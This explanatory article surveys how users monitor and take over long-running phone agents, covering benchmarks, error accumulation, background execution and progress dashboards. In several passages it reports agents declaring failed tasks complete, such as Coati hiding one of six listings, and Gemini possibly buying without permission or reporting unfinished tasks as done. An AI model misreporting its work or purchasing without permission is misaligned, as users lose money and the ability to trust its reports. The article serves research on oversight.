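# Checking on and taking over long-running phone agents

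## What is a phone agent, and why does someone have to check on it?

A phone agent is an AI system that operates a phone's apps as a person would, by reading the screen and tapping, swiping and typing. The user states a task in ordinary language and the agent works through the apps until it has a result. Phone agents are a type of computer-use agent, which is an agent that operates graphical interfaces on phones, on desktops or in browsers. Most phone apps offer no interface for other programs, so an agent usually has to use the screen.

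A run is one execution of a task, from the request to the final result. It can last less than a minute or much longer. Someone has to check on agents because they still fail fairly often and sometimes report success when they have failed. On a phone, that person is nearly always the user.

### The agent's loop

A phone agent repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action, and carries it out. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) reprints the instructions for M3A, the agent that comes with the AndroidWorld benchmark. These instructions give the underlying model the user's goal, the current screenshot, a copy of that screenshot with numbered boxes around some of the buttons and fields, and a written history of what the agent has done so far. The model must answer with one action from a fixed list. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements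 on the screen.

A phone agent chooses from a short list of actions. Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent, described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), can tap, long-press, type, drag, open an app, press a system button and wait. It can also ask the user a question, or end the task by telling the user whether it succeeded or failed.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent as it deletes a video called backup_funny_zebra.mp4 from a phone's Movies folder. The agent opens the Files app, reads the new screen, navigates the menu, reads the screen again and enters the Movies folder. It then searches for the file, deletes it, confirms the deletion and verifies that the file is gone. The task takes seven steps, and each one depends on the agent having understood the screen before it.

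An agent's action may not have its intended effect. Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coati* that when an agent taps a button, Android reports only that it accepted the tap. The agent has to work out from the next screen whether the button responded or a pop-up got in the way, and that screen may not show which happened. Coati is a phone agent that users install as an ordinary Android app. In two of its attempts to take a photo, the shutter didn't respond to the taps, but the agent's final check passed the task anyway because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a picture.

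### Why runs grow long

Seven steps is a short run. Gu and colleagues report an average of 14.3 steps per task for AndroidWorld and 27.8 for MobileWorld, a newer benchmark in which most tasks involve more than one app.

A single task can require a phone agent to search in several apps. In one demonstration of Qwen-UI-Agent, a user is meeting a friend for coffee. The agent looks up the address in the map app Amap, then uses the review app Dianping to find the most popular café within a kilometre and saves its name. Finally, it reads three posts on the social network RedNote to learn which coffee people recommend. In each app, the agent has to type, wait for pages to load and scroll, and it has to carry what it learned from one app to the next.

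Real phones add interruptions. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 571 long phone tasks, averaging 26 steps, and deliberately kept the pop-up ads, missing permissions and logged-out accounts that came up along the way. An agent's own mistakes also lengthen a run. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents in general. Something similar happens on phones, where leading models used all 50 allowed steps in 51% of their failures on the iPhone benchmark in *iOSWorld* (2026). A user therefore can't tell from the running time alone whether a task is hard or the agent is repeating itself without making progress.

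Run times vary widely. Coati averaged 172 seconds per AndroidWorld task, or about 13 seconds a step. At that pace, a run of MobileWorld length would take around six minutes. On a physical phone, one task whose target page was several menus deep took Coati 31 steps and nearly seven minutes when a large model decided every step. Other designs are much quicker. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *UIAnchor* that theirs takes about two seconds a step, roughly the speed of a person.

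### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 50 steps:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that errs once in a hundred steps fails about 40% of 50-step runs. To finish 95% of them, it could err only about once in a thousand steps.

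Measurements show this pattern, at least for agents that work in a computer's command line. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), the best model passed 88% of the segments it reached and the weakest passed 74%. Over six segments, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%, widening the gap between them.

The calculation is too pessimistic for phones in one respect, because agents recover from some errors. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests how phone agents perform after a first error. Mobile-Agent-v3-7B recovered in 31 of 80 cases and MobileRun in 54. If an agent recovers from half its errors, the chance that a step ruins the run falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the 50-step run succeeds about 78% of the time.

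Multiplying success rates can also be too optimistic, because errors on a phone are not independent. Zhou and colleagues observe that a single wrong tap can open the wrong page, and the agent then makes further errors because it is mistaken about where it is. Combining sub-tasks (the parts of a task that a system lists and completes separately) is also a separate skill. In *MobileWeave*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small phone model on single-function tasks, then gave it 253 combined tasks whose parts it could each complete reliably. Its success rate was low on 42 of them, which multiplying the success rates of the parts would not have predicted. The drop was steeper in iOSWorld, where the best configuration completed 93% of the tasks within one app and 37% of those spanning several.

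### How often runs succeed

AndroidWorld is the standard test. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated Android phone, and it checks the state of the apps afterwards, so an agent gets no credit for just saying that it has finished. In October 2026, the top seven entries on its public leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%, compared with a human reference of 80%. Among general-purpose models, He and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 90.5%, using only screenshots to see the phone.

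These scores depend heavily on the rules. The agent FinalRun has a published score of 97.4%, but it scored 71.6% when the AndroidFlux team ran it again, and 59.9% when Ying and colleagues ran it with a different model. They held every agent to the official budget, about ten steps for a simple task, whereas the released versions of rival agents allow up to 120. They also gave no credit for tasks that an agent completed by writing directly into an app's database. Under those rules, Coati scored 86.5%. A user may be happy to let an agent take 120 steps, but will then have a longer run to check on.

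MobileWorld tests agents on longer tasks. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) describes tasks in communication, shopping and office apps, 62.2% of which involve more than one app. The usual score covers the 117 tasks that an agent can complete through the screen alone and excludes 45 in which the agent has to ask the user because the instructions are incomplete. Qwen-UI-Agent reached 82.1% in July 2026 with 50 steps per task, and 85.5% with 100. The 82.1% was still the highest score in an October comparison in *Trace2World* (2026). In November, He et al. reported 76.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 77.8% for Qwen3.8-Max.

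Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *VenusBench-Mobile*, by starting from what users want and then choosing the apps. Its 149 tasks include vague or impossible requests, screens that change while the agent is working, and outside disruptions. The best agent completed 36.9% of them. When some tasks were repeated with small changes, such as dark mode or a Chinese interface, the most consistent agent succeeded under all five settings in only 15% of cases.

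That 36.9% was scored by Gemini 3 Pro paired with a specialised screen-reading model, and it is out of date. On MobileWorld, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 62.4% (GPT-5.5) to 70.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and then 76.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol). Today's agents would very probably do better on VenusBench-Mobile too, but how much better is unknown.

None of these figures reliably predicts how well an agent will work on a particular person's phone. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), the same kinds of note-taking task succeeded 52.1% of the time in one notes app and 17.9% in another, averaged over the agents tested. Two developers have built their own tests on physical phones, with very different results. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 92.2% on Alibaba's, which has 409 tasks in 104 apps. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on its makers' own physical-phone test. The two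 physical-phone tests use different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. The 92.2% also excludes runs that failed because of a CAPTCHA, an expired login or a network fault. Excluding them is fair for grading a model, but they are the runs in which the user needs a person to step in.

The most worrying failures for a user are those the agent reports as successes. When FinalRun declared an AndroidWorld task complete, it was wrong 14.5% of the time. Coati, which checks its own work against evidence from the phone, was wrong 5.4% of the time. A silent error is a mistake that leaves the run looking normal and the result plausible. In one run, Coati had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. It hid one of six and declared the task complete. The other five were further down the list, off the screen.

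### What is particular to phones

The agent and its user share a small screen, and some of the targets the agent has to tap are only about five millimetres across. Any display of the agent's progress takes space from the app underneath. Ying and colleagues found that Coati's overlay, a floating panel where users can follow and stop a task, could also hide most of a screen from the agent. Android treats whatever lies beneath a touchable window as invisible, so the agent could read only 2 of the 63 elements on one screen. When the panel let touches pass through while the agent read the screen, it could read 62.

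On a desktop, a user can often move the agent's window aside and keep working. A phone generally gives the whole display to one app, so either the agent uses the screen while the user waits, or it works on a virtual display and the user doesn't see what it is doing.

The agent works in the user's real accounts, most of which are already logged in. Its messages go out under the user's name, and its orders may go to a saved card. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example, not specific to phones, in which an agent takes 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them matter much, because they change something in the outside world. The agent renames an account and sends a message to the wrong person. Coati nearly made a similar mistake on a physical phone when it filled in an order form with two copies instead of the three the user had asked for. An automatic check caught the error just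 before the agent reached the "Submit order" button. Ying and colleagues note that without this check, the agent could have discovered the error only after placing the order.

Zhou and colleagues argue that phone agents are most valuable to people who are driving, on the move or otherwise busy with their hands, and to people with visual impairments. Someone who is walking down a street or talking to a friend has good reason to hand a long sequence of small taps to an agent, but can't easily watch the agent work.

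### Approving, watching and checking

A user can oversee a run by approving steps, by watching, or by checking now and then.

With step approval, the agent proposes each action and waits for the user to say yes. This is the tightest of the three kinds of control, but it would interrupt the user 28 times over a run of MobileWorld length, nearly always for inconsequential taps. People asked that often may well stop reading the requests. Practical systems therefore ask for approval only for a few kinds of action. Qwen-UI-Agent can ask for confirmation before it handles sensitive data or makes a payment. It can also request a takeover, in which the user operates the apps directly while the agent waits.

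A user can watch the run live and step in when something looks wrong. This can catch an error before the next one builds on it, but it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Watching takes about as long as doing the task by hand if the agent needs two seconds per step, and far longer if it needs thirteen.

The remaining option is checking, which means looking briefly at the run, without giving a new instruction, before going back to something else. It is the only one of the three that suits a six-minute run and a user in the middle of a conversation. However, the agent can send the wrong message between looks, and at each look the user has to work out what has happened since the last one from the screen, a log or a progress dashboard that gathers the state of the run in one place.

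Designers faced these choices before language models existed. In "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999), Eric Horvitz advised them to weigh the expected benefit of an automatic action against the harm of a wrong guess, and to consider the user's attention when timing an interruption. A year later, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described ten levels of automation. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves; at a higher one, it acts first and informs the human afterwards. They also argued that a single system can use different levels for different functions, so a phone agent might compare cafés on its own but need approval before paying for anything.

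## What can the user see while the agent works?

What the user can see depends first on where the agent runs the apps. Most phone agents run them either in the foreground or in the background, according to Kim, Joung and colleagues (2026) in *AgentLens*. In foreground execution, the agent works on the screen in front of the user, which makes the work as visible as possible but stops the user from doing anything else with the phone. In background execution, the agent works out of sight, so the user can keep using the phone but has little idea of what the agent is doing.

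A foreground agent needs no special display, because the app itself shows every page, tap and typed word. But the agent occupies the phone, and using the phone during a run can disrupt it. If the user opens a message halfway through a six-minute run, the agent's next screenshot shows the message instead of the shop, and the agent has to navigate back. If the user scrolls a list just after the agent has read it, the agent may tap whichever item has moved to where its target was. The screen also shows only where the agent is now, not why it went there or what it read three pages earlier.

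When the agent runs in the background, the user doesn't see its taps, so they can't tell a wrong one from a right one. They learn about the run only from what the designer chose to show, such as a notification, a status line or a live picture of the hidden app.

### How an app runs without appearing on the screen

An Android app draws its interface for a display that the operating system assigns to it, and Android passes the finished picture to the phone's panel. A virtual display has a size and a resolution like any other display but no panel. Android keeps its picture in memory, where a program with the right permission can read it.

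Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AOHP*, built a modified version of Android that gives agents such displays. On an ordinary phone, they point out, an app's life is tied to the physical screen: Android normally pauses an app when another one covers it. An app on a virtual display still has a screen of its own, so it can keep working. A background run then goes like this:

1. The system creates a virtual display and opens the app on it. The physical screen goes on showing whatever the user was doing.
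2. The app loads its page and draws it as usual, and Android stores the picture in memory.
3. The agent reads the page and picks an action. AOHP gives it a structured description of the page, and a picture for anything the description can't capture.
4. The system delivers the tap, swipe or text to the virtual display, and the app responds as it would to a finger.
5. If the user wants to look, the system can copy the picture into a window on the physical screen.

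The last step lets the user check on an agent that is running in the background, and it isn't technically difficult. A demonstration program that Google publishes with Android's source code opens an app on a new virtual display and streams the picture to a second device.

Background execution is most useful when a task involves waiting. In one of AOHP's test tasks, the agent sets a five-minute timer, waits for it to finish, and then texts a contact that lunch is ready. A foreground agent could tie up the phone for those five minutes, even though the task takes only a few taps. Virtual displays also let an agent do independent jobs at the same time, such as searching several shops for the same shoes. Zhao and colleagues would let these searches run freely but require the user to confirm a purchase.

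AOHP's test results are good, but they provide little evidence about virtual displays. OpenClaw fully completed 20 of 30 tasks on AOHP and 13 of the same 30 on standard Android. The 11 tasks that it completed on both took a total of 34 minutes on standard Android and 19 on AOHP. However, AOHP also changes how agents read screens, handle files and receive notifications, and Zhao and colleagues credit those changes for the time saved. They didn't test the displays separately or study how users followed the runs. They also list unsolved problems: background apps compete with the user's own for memory and heat up the phone, and the tools for reviewing a run's trace need work.

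A virtual display hides the app's picture, but the hidden app still shares its data with the visible one, including the account, saved addresses and shopping cart. A user who stops a background grocery order halfway may find half the groceries in the cart the next time they open the app.

Google has built a similar feature into Android itself. Its developer guide, *Android Computer Control*, describes how an assistant asks for a session covering up to six apps, which it can use one after another. Android asks the user for permission and runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps, swipes and typing. It can also hand control to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction, and the user can ask to take over. Developers don't have to change their apps.

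Only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled can use Computer Control, and Android allows one active session at a time. Agents that users install as ordinary apps, such as Coati, can't use Computer Control. On standard Android phones, whether an agent runs in the foreground or background therefore depends partly on who made it.

### Showing the app when the user is needed

In a series of preliminary studies, Kim and colleagues found that people preferred an agent that works in the background and shows something when it needs the user. The best way to show it depended on the task.

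AgentLens, the phone agent they built, follows both findings. It runs apps on a virtual display and, when it has to communicate with the user, lays one of three views over whatever is on the physical screen:

- **Full UI** shows the app's whole screen.
- **Partial UI** shows only a part of it.
- **GenUI** shows a new interface that the system generates for the occasion.

Kim and colleagues added communication actions to the usual taps and swipes in AgentLens, so the agent can also respond to a screen by showing the user something. It chooses a view that suits the situation as part of its ordinary loop.

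Suppose an agent is booking cinema tickets. To choose seats, the user needs to see the full screen, because the seating plan only makes sense as a whole. To approve the price, they may need only the part of the checkout page that shows the total. If the agent has looked up showings in two cinemas' apps, a generated list would be more useful than a page from either app, because neither has one that compares them.

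The smaller views take up less of the user's screen and attention but leave more to the agent's judgement. A cropped checkout page could show the right total and leave out the wrong date. A generated list could repeat the agent's misreading of a showing time, whereas the full screen would let the user see the original.

Kim and colleagues tested AgentLens in a controlled study with 21 participants, 18 of whom preferred it. It also had the best usability score of the designs they compared, 1.94 on the Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. Participants rated their intention to adopt it at 6.43 out of 7.

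With so few participants, the share of similar people who would prefer AgentLens could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Even the bottom of that range is a clear majority, so the study is decent evidence that people like a background agent that shows itself when it needs them. It is also the most direct evidence there is on how a phone agent should appear to its user, because AgentLens operates phone apps rather than a browser or desktop. But preference, usability and intention to adopt measure how people felt about the design, not whether they would notice a mistake on the display.

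### Letting the user look in between

AgentLens decides when to appear, which leaves out the user who wonders, two minutes into a run, how it is going. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AgentLens for this, arguing that choosing a good view for when the agent needs help doesn't settle how the user gets back to the task at any other time.

Jin and colleagues' November 2026 position paper is about agents that handle side tasks on a desktop computer. These tasks may run for minutes or hours, while the user attends to them for a few seconds at a time. Jin and colleagues want the user to be able to leave a task without stopping it and to understand it quickly on returning. They start from "calm technology", Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown's idea from the 1990s that a device should stay at the edge of a person's attention and move to the centre only when needed.

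They distinguish three things a user may want to do with a running task. *Delegating* means stating a goal in words or revising one. *Adjusting* means using an existing control, such as a pause button. *Checking* means only reading the task's state. They don't count a request from the agent as a fourth kind of interaction, because the user answers it by doing one of these three things.

All three work on a single record of the task, which Jin and colleagues write as

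*T* = ⟨*G*, *C*, *S*, *A*, *H*⟩

Here is how the record might look for the coffee errand that Alibaba demonstrated with Qwen-UI-Agent, halfway through:

| Part of the record | Contents for the coffee errand |
|---|---|
| *G*, the goal | Find a popular café and the coffee that people recommend there |
| *C*, the constraints | Within a kilometre of the meeting place |
| *S*, the current state | Address found; comparing cafés in Dianping |
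| *A*, the available actions | Pause, stop, open the app |
| *H*, the history | The searches and pages so far |

The user can change the goal and constraints by delegating, trigger one of the available actions by adjusting, and read the state by checking. The agent updates the state and history as it works, whether or not anyone is looking.

A user who returns to an agent in a chat window has to work out the state of the task from old messages or ask for a summary. If the system stores the state separately from the chat, it can show "comparing cafés in Dianping" right away and keep the history for users who want to know how the agent got there.

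The record also helps keep the controls consistent. If a user asks for instrumental jazz instead of the current music, the goal changes, but the pause button can stay where it is and do the same thing. Jin and colleagues argue that someone who looks at a task for three seconds relies on what they learned on their last visit, so a button that changes function without notice is worse than one that disappears. They also want the interface to make it clear when the agent can't tell what state the task is in. This often happens with phone agents because the screen doesn't always show whether the last tap worked.

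The desktop prototype Orvlet runs tasks in a separate background browser. Each task appears at the edge of the user's workspace as a pill, a small rounded label with the task's name, its status and one main button. After three seconds without activity, the pill turns semi-transparent unless the user has to respond to something. It becomes solid again when the mouse pointer reaches it, and it can open into a card with more information and controls. If Orvlet needs an answer, it shows the question at the edge of the workspace until the user reads or dismisses it. It doesn't move the cursor into the reply box, so someone typing a manuscript can finish their sentence.

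Jin and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear whether people understand a task faster with Orvlet. Their examples are also easy. Orvlet plays background music, shows the time in two cities, counts down to a break, looks up how many stars a software project has on GitHub and compares two share prices. The state of each task fits on a small card, and the user can hear whether the music has stopped. A phone agent thirty steps into a grocery order has much more to report than "in progress".

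Fading the pill makes the task easier to ignore, which is the intention when all is well but a drawback when something goes wrong. The pill becomes solid again only if the user goes to it or the agent detects that it needs something. If the agent has put the wrong item in the cart and hasn't detected the mistake, the pill fades as usual.

Jin and colleagues discuss two more difficulties that would be worse on a phone. A compact display may hide a rarely used control when the user urgently needs it, and several tasks may need the user's attention at once. A phone has less room for controls than a desktop. It also has no mouse pointer to hover with, so a phone version would need another way to open the card.

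OpenPhone, an Android-based operating system available as a developer preview, can continue a task after the conversation that started it has ended. Its system panel lists the runs in progress, the reason each one started, the agent's latest message and anything that needs the user's review. The reason matters because OpenPhone can start work by itself, for example when the user misses a call from a particular number, so users may find runs they don't remember requesting.

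### What phone agents on the market show

ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant was an early attempt to sell an agent built into the phone's operating system. The company released it as a technical preview on December 1, 2025, on the nubia M153, a prototype phone that cost 3,499 yuan, according to Pandaily's *Doubao Phone Assistant Technical Preview Debuts as First True System-Level AI*. The assistant could read the screen and carry out tasks across several apps, such as comparing prices. Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) describes the phone as an engineering sample that ByteDance's partner ZTE sold in small quantities. ByteDance needs phone makers to authorise the assistant because it requires deep access to the system.

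Lawfare reported that many of China's largest apps blocked the phone within days. One objection, from banks, was that they couldn't tell the agent's taps from the user's. If an app treats both kinds of tap alike, its order history can't show the user whether they or the agent placed an order, so the user has to rely on a record kept by the agent or the phone.

Google's Gemini is the clearer example of how a commercial phone agent shows its work. Google announced the feature, which it calls screen automation, in February 2026 for rides, food and groceries. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) describes an app running in a "secure, virtual window" while the user keeps using the phone. The feature was still in beta in mid-2026, according to the help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. It worked in English, in selected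 apps, on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and on the Galaxy S26 in Korea.

A run begins with a request such as "Book a ride to the airport". Gemini may ask for details and show a plan, which the user can confirm or change. It then works in the background, even if the user closes the chat. While it does, the user has three controls:

- **View progress**, in the chat or in a notification that updates during the run, opens a live picture of the virtual phone on which Gemini is working.
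- **Take control**, inside that view, lets the user operate the app.
- **Stop task**, in the notification, ends the run. In the chat, the user has to tap "Stop response" first.

The notification therefore does much the same job as Orvlet's pill. It stays out of the way and gives the user quick access to the live view and the stop button. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*, which covers a later and broader version of the feature, mentions a progress bar from which the user can stop Gemini at any time.

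When Gemini finishes its part, it leaves the last step to the user. An example notification in Google's announcement reads "Finish up your task" and has a button that opens the food-delivery app DoorDash with the order ready. This is a natural time to check, since the user has to look at the order anyway and hasn't yet paid for it.

Google is less consistent about how much checking the user should do before then. Its announcement presents the feature as a way to hand off a chore and carry on using the phone, but a footnote tells users to "supervise closely". The help page is more direct, calling monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". It asks users to be especially watchful when a mistake could cause problems, and makes them responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. A user who followed this advice strictly would spend the run watching the virtual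 phone, and would gain little from the task running in the background.

Google's descriptions of how Gemini handles payments are similarly inconsistent. *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page in Google's online store, promises that Gemini "never spends your money" or completes a booking until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. But the help page lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make, along with adding the wrong quantity to a cart and reporting an unfinished task as done. The help page is the safer guide because, although Gemini is designed to ask for confirmation, it must first recognise that it has reached a purchase.

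Google describes the live view as a view of the virtual phone as Gemini works, and doesn't mention a list of completed steps or a way to go back to earlier screens in its instructions. This limitation matters more the longer the run. Someone who opens the view four minutes into a grocery order can see the cart, but not the search results from which Gemini picked the items or the cheaper brand it passed over.

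## How does a progress dashboard summarise a long run?

A live view shows only the app's current screen, while a progress dashboard also shows what came before. The dashboard lists the parts of the task, marks those the agent has completed, and holds the execution trace, which is the ordered record of what the agent saw and did. A user who comes back after four minutes can look up what happened while they were away.

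*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard of this kind for a phone agent. DroidRetriever looks for information in the apps on a person's phone, takes screenshots of the relevant pages and writes a report from them. Its runs are easier to summarise than those of most agents, such as one that orders groceries or changes a booking, because its searches are largely independent and each one ends on a page that the system can save.

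### Splitting the request

A language model first chooses which apps to use, based on the request and a list of the apps installed on the phone. If the user has named an app, the model uses that one. Otherwise, it chooses up to three that seem relevant.

Next, the model decides whether to use each app's search function. If so, it writes up to three search terms, and each combination of an app and a term becomes one sub-task. If the task needs no search term, the original request becomes a single sub-task.

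The model also decides how many pages to read per search. In *focused* mode, the agent stops at one page of details, such as a restaurant's menu. In *list-view* mode, it stays on the page of search results, which is enough for comparing flights. In *multi-page* mode, it opens several results in turn, up to a limit the user sets, for example to collect reviews.

These limits keep the run to a predictable size. Three apps with three search terms each make nine searches, and if the user allows five pages per search, the agent reads at most 45 pages. The limits also make a checklist possible, because the searches are set before the run starts.

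In a test with 22 tasks, the model chose suitable apps for all but one, where it added an irrelevant app. It picked the right reading mode for 82% of the tasks, but for only 63% of those that called for a list view. It tended to treat these as multi-page tasks and open results one by one. Bian and colleagues consider this mostly harmless because the final report leaves out unneeded information, though in a few cases the agent collected fewer results. If each line of the checklist gives only an app and a search term, a user who reads it at the start can spot an irrelevant app but not a wrong reading mode.

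### From the agent's steps to a tick

DroidRetriever works through the sub-tasks one at a time:

1. Small vision models turn the current screenshot into a text description and record the position of each button and field.
2. A language model, the navigator, reads the description and the list of previous actions, and chooses one action.
3. The system carries out the action and reads the new screen.
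4. Another language model, the evaluator, judges whether the sub-task is complete. It also judges whether the user needs to take over, as on a login or payment screen.
5. When the sub-task is complete, the system scrolls down four times, stitches the screenshots into one long image and saves it for the report.
6. The system goes back to the search results, opens the app again or moves to the next app, depending on what remains.

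The evaluator judges completion mainly by the type of page. A list-view search is complete when the agent reaches the search results, and a focused search when it reaches a page of details. For a hotel search, the screen must show room prices for a specific hotel. For shopping, it must show a product page, which the evaluator can recognise by options such as "Shopping Cart". A tick therefore means that the evaluator accepted the page, but the agent may not have found the right answer.

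Throughout the run, the system logs the sub-tasks, screenshots, tap positions, page changes, interventions and current status. The dashboard is a web page that reads the latest log every two seconds, a delay that hardly matters to someone who has been away for several minutes. Because it draws on the log, it can show screenshots and taps directly without relying on the agent to describe its own work.

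DroidRetriever works on the phone's visible screen, where it flashes a purple rectangle over each element before tapping it. A full-screen dashboard on the same display would cover the app that the agent needs to read. Users could avoid this by opening the dashboard's web page on another device, or designers could have the agent run in the background.

### What the display shows

The dashboard has a checklist, a trace and, at the bottom, space for the final report. The trace is a map of the pages the agent visited, with colours for the most important ones.

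| Element | What it shows | Question for a returning user |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | All the sub-tasks, with completed ones marked | How much is done, and what is left? |
| Tabs | The trace, divided by app and search term | Where has the agent looked? |
| Screenshots with a fingertip icon | The pages visited and the position of each tap | How did the agent get here? |
| Blue highlight | The current screen | Where is the agent now? |
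| Green mark | Pages saved for the report | What has it found so far? |
| Orange border | A point where the user intervened | Which part did I do myself? |
| Report | The answer, with links to the saved screenshots | What is the answer, and what is it based on? |

The blue highlight comes from debugging, where programmers step through a program and see which line it has reached. The green pages are milestones, so a user with only ten seconds can look at those and skip the menus and search boxes in between.

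The fingertip icon helps explain why an unexpected page appeared. If the icon is on the wrong shop, the agent made a mistake. If it is on the right shop and the next screen shows an advertisement, the app interrupted the task. Without the icon, the two screenshots would look the same in both cases.

The orange border marks a point in the trace where the user intervened. It matters most in long runs, when a user may have changed a filter early on and forgotten about it by the time the results arrive. With the border there, they don't have to wonder why the agent changed course.

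None of the colours stands for a failure, and the checklist marks only completion. A search may therefore look much the same whether the agent has spent three minutes opening the wrong pages or hasn't started. To tell the difference, the user has to find the blue highlight and read the screenshots around it.

Some commercial agents combine similar elements. Manus, a general-purpose agent that works on its own computer, has a task checklist beside a live preview and a dial for replaying the run, according to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025). The dial orders the run by time, whereas DroidRetriever's tabs organise it by app and search term. A user who wants to see what the agent found in a particular app can open its tab directly in DroidRetriever, but would have to search the replay for the right moment in Manus.

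### The search for cookies

Bian and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented user, Irene, who asks her phone for the earliest pickup time at the nearest Crumbl Cookies shop. She doesn't name an app, so DroidRetriever picks two that she has installed, DoorDash and Uber Eats. The checklist has one line for finding "Crumbl" on DoorDash and another for finding it on Uber Eats.

Irene puts the phone away and goes for coffee. Later the phone vibrates, because Uber Eats wants her to log in. She does so, taps a button to hand control back, and soon has her answer. If the agent searches the apps in the order listed, the dashboard would look roughly like this at the three points where she might check it:

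| | At the start | At the login pause | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Nothing ticked | DoorDash ticked | Both ticked |
| DoorDash tab | First screen, in blue | Pages visited, with the shop's page in green | The same pages |
| Uber Eats tab | Empty | Login screen in blue | Orange border at the login, shop's page in green |
| Status or report | Running | Paused because Uber Eats requires a login | Comparison of both apps, with pickup in 5 minutes through Uber Eats |

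The checklist lets Irene check the plan before the agent starts work. If she had wanted the agent to look in Crumbl's own app, she could have seen at once that this step was missing.

When the agent pauses, the user needs to know what she has to do and whether she has lost any work. The dashboard shows why the agent stopped, and the tick shows that the DoorDash search is safe. DroidRetriever doesn't record what users do while they are in control, so the trace marks the login but doesn't contain her password.

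At the end, Irene can tap a citation in the report to open the saved Uber Eats page, with the pickup time and the shop's address highlighted. The system creates this link by finding the text on the saved pages that most closely matches the report's wording. She can check the time without having to find the shop again in Uber Eats.

However, the saved page shows the pickup time as it was when the agent took the screenshot. If Irene needed ten minutes to notice the vibration, the DoorDash time would be ten minutes older than the Uber Eats time, and the comparison might be wrong even though both screenshots were genuine. A timestamp next to each green page would reveal the gap, which would be useful for any task that involves prices, seats or delivery times.

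### Cards for a coding agent

Much of a coding agent's work is reading files and running commands, so screenshots would show little of it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a system that works with the coding agent OpenCode and draws the agent's actions instead. It gives each request a tab and divides the work into cards, one for each sub-task or helper agent.

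A card contains a flow diagram from the request to the outcome. Each node is one action, such as reading a file, running a command or asking the user a question. An icon shows the type of action, and larger nodes represent actions that took longer. A node's opacity reflects how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) the action used. Failed actions are red. Below the diagram, a summary gives the running time, token use, cost and number of calls to the language model.

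One participant in a study of VibeTrace asked the agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the comparison as a web page. Two helpers worked in parallel, and three red nodes appeared in the second one's diagram. One was for a search request refused because of a usage limit, which was harmless because the next searches worked. The other two showed that the agent had failed to save its notes because it had no tool for writing files. The web page never appeared. The participant used the red nodes to trace the problem to the missing tool, but he had to open them to learn which errors mattered.

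Red nodes would be less dependable on a phone, because a tap can fail without the error message that a failed command usually produces. If the agent doesn't notice the failure, the node won't turn red.

VibeTrace also shows changes of direction. If the user goes back to an earlier step and gives new instructions, a new branch starts there, and the abandoned one stays visible beside it. Another participant did this after the agent chose the colours for a meal-planning app without asking. The new branch kept the earlier discussion of the app's features and dropped the design. A coding agent can often restore earlier versions of its files as well. On a phone, a branch could show where the plan changed, but it wouldn't mean that the apps had returned to their earlier state, because the agent can't undo actions such as sending a message.

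Unlike DroidRetriever's colours, VibeTrace's node sizes show where the time went. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for long-running general agents that has a separate tab for time, with a timeline of how long each activity took. Three other tabs show the same trace as a feed of the agent's reasoning and actions, a technical log, and a console with the commands that the agent ran. For a phone user, the timeline would probably be the most useful addition. It could show, for example, that a six-minute run spent four minutes waiting for a login.

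### A graph for a scientific agent

A checklist doesn't show which results depend on which. In Qwen-UI-Agent's coffee errand, a wrong address would lead to the wrong café and so to the wrong coffee, but a checklist would mark all three steps as equally successful.

*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to show how the sub-tasks of a scientific research agent depend on each other. Each node is a completed sub-task, such as preparing a dataset. An arrow from one node to another means that the second relied on the first, not just that it came later. In one case, an agent studied which frequencies of brain activity best reveal a person's emotions. Its graph had four parallel branches, one for each frequency band, which met at a node containing the conclusion.

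The research agent reports each completed sub-task to a monitor, a separate language-model agent, which writes a graph node for the sub-task and decides what it depended on. An ordinary program then rejects any node whose supposed source doesn't exist or whose dependency arrows would form a loop, and adds the valid nodes to a record that nobody can change afterwards. The user sees the conversation with the agent on the left, the graph in the middle and the details of a selected node on the right.

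Five experts tried the system on seven research tasks and judged 101 of the 103 nodes and 120 of the 125 arrows correct. The monitor sometimes missed a dependency, such as the one between setting up the software and the experiments that used it. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look like a sequence. Nodes also appeared late when the research agent finished several sub-tasks before reporting them.

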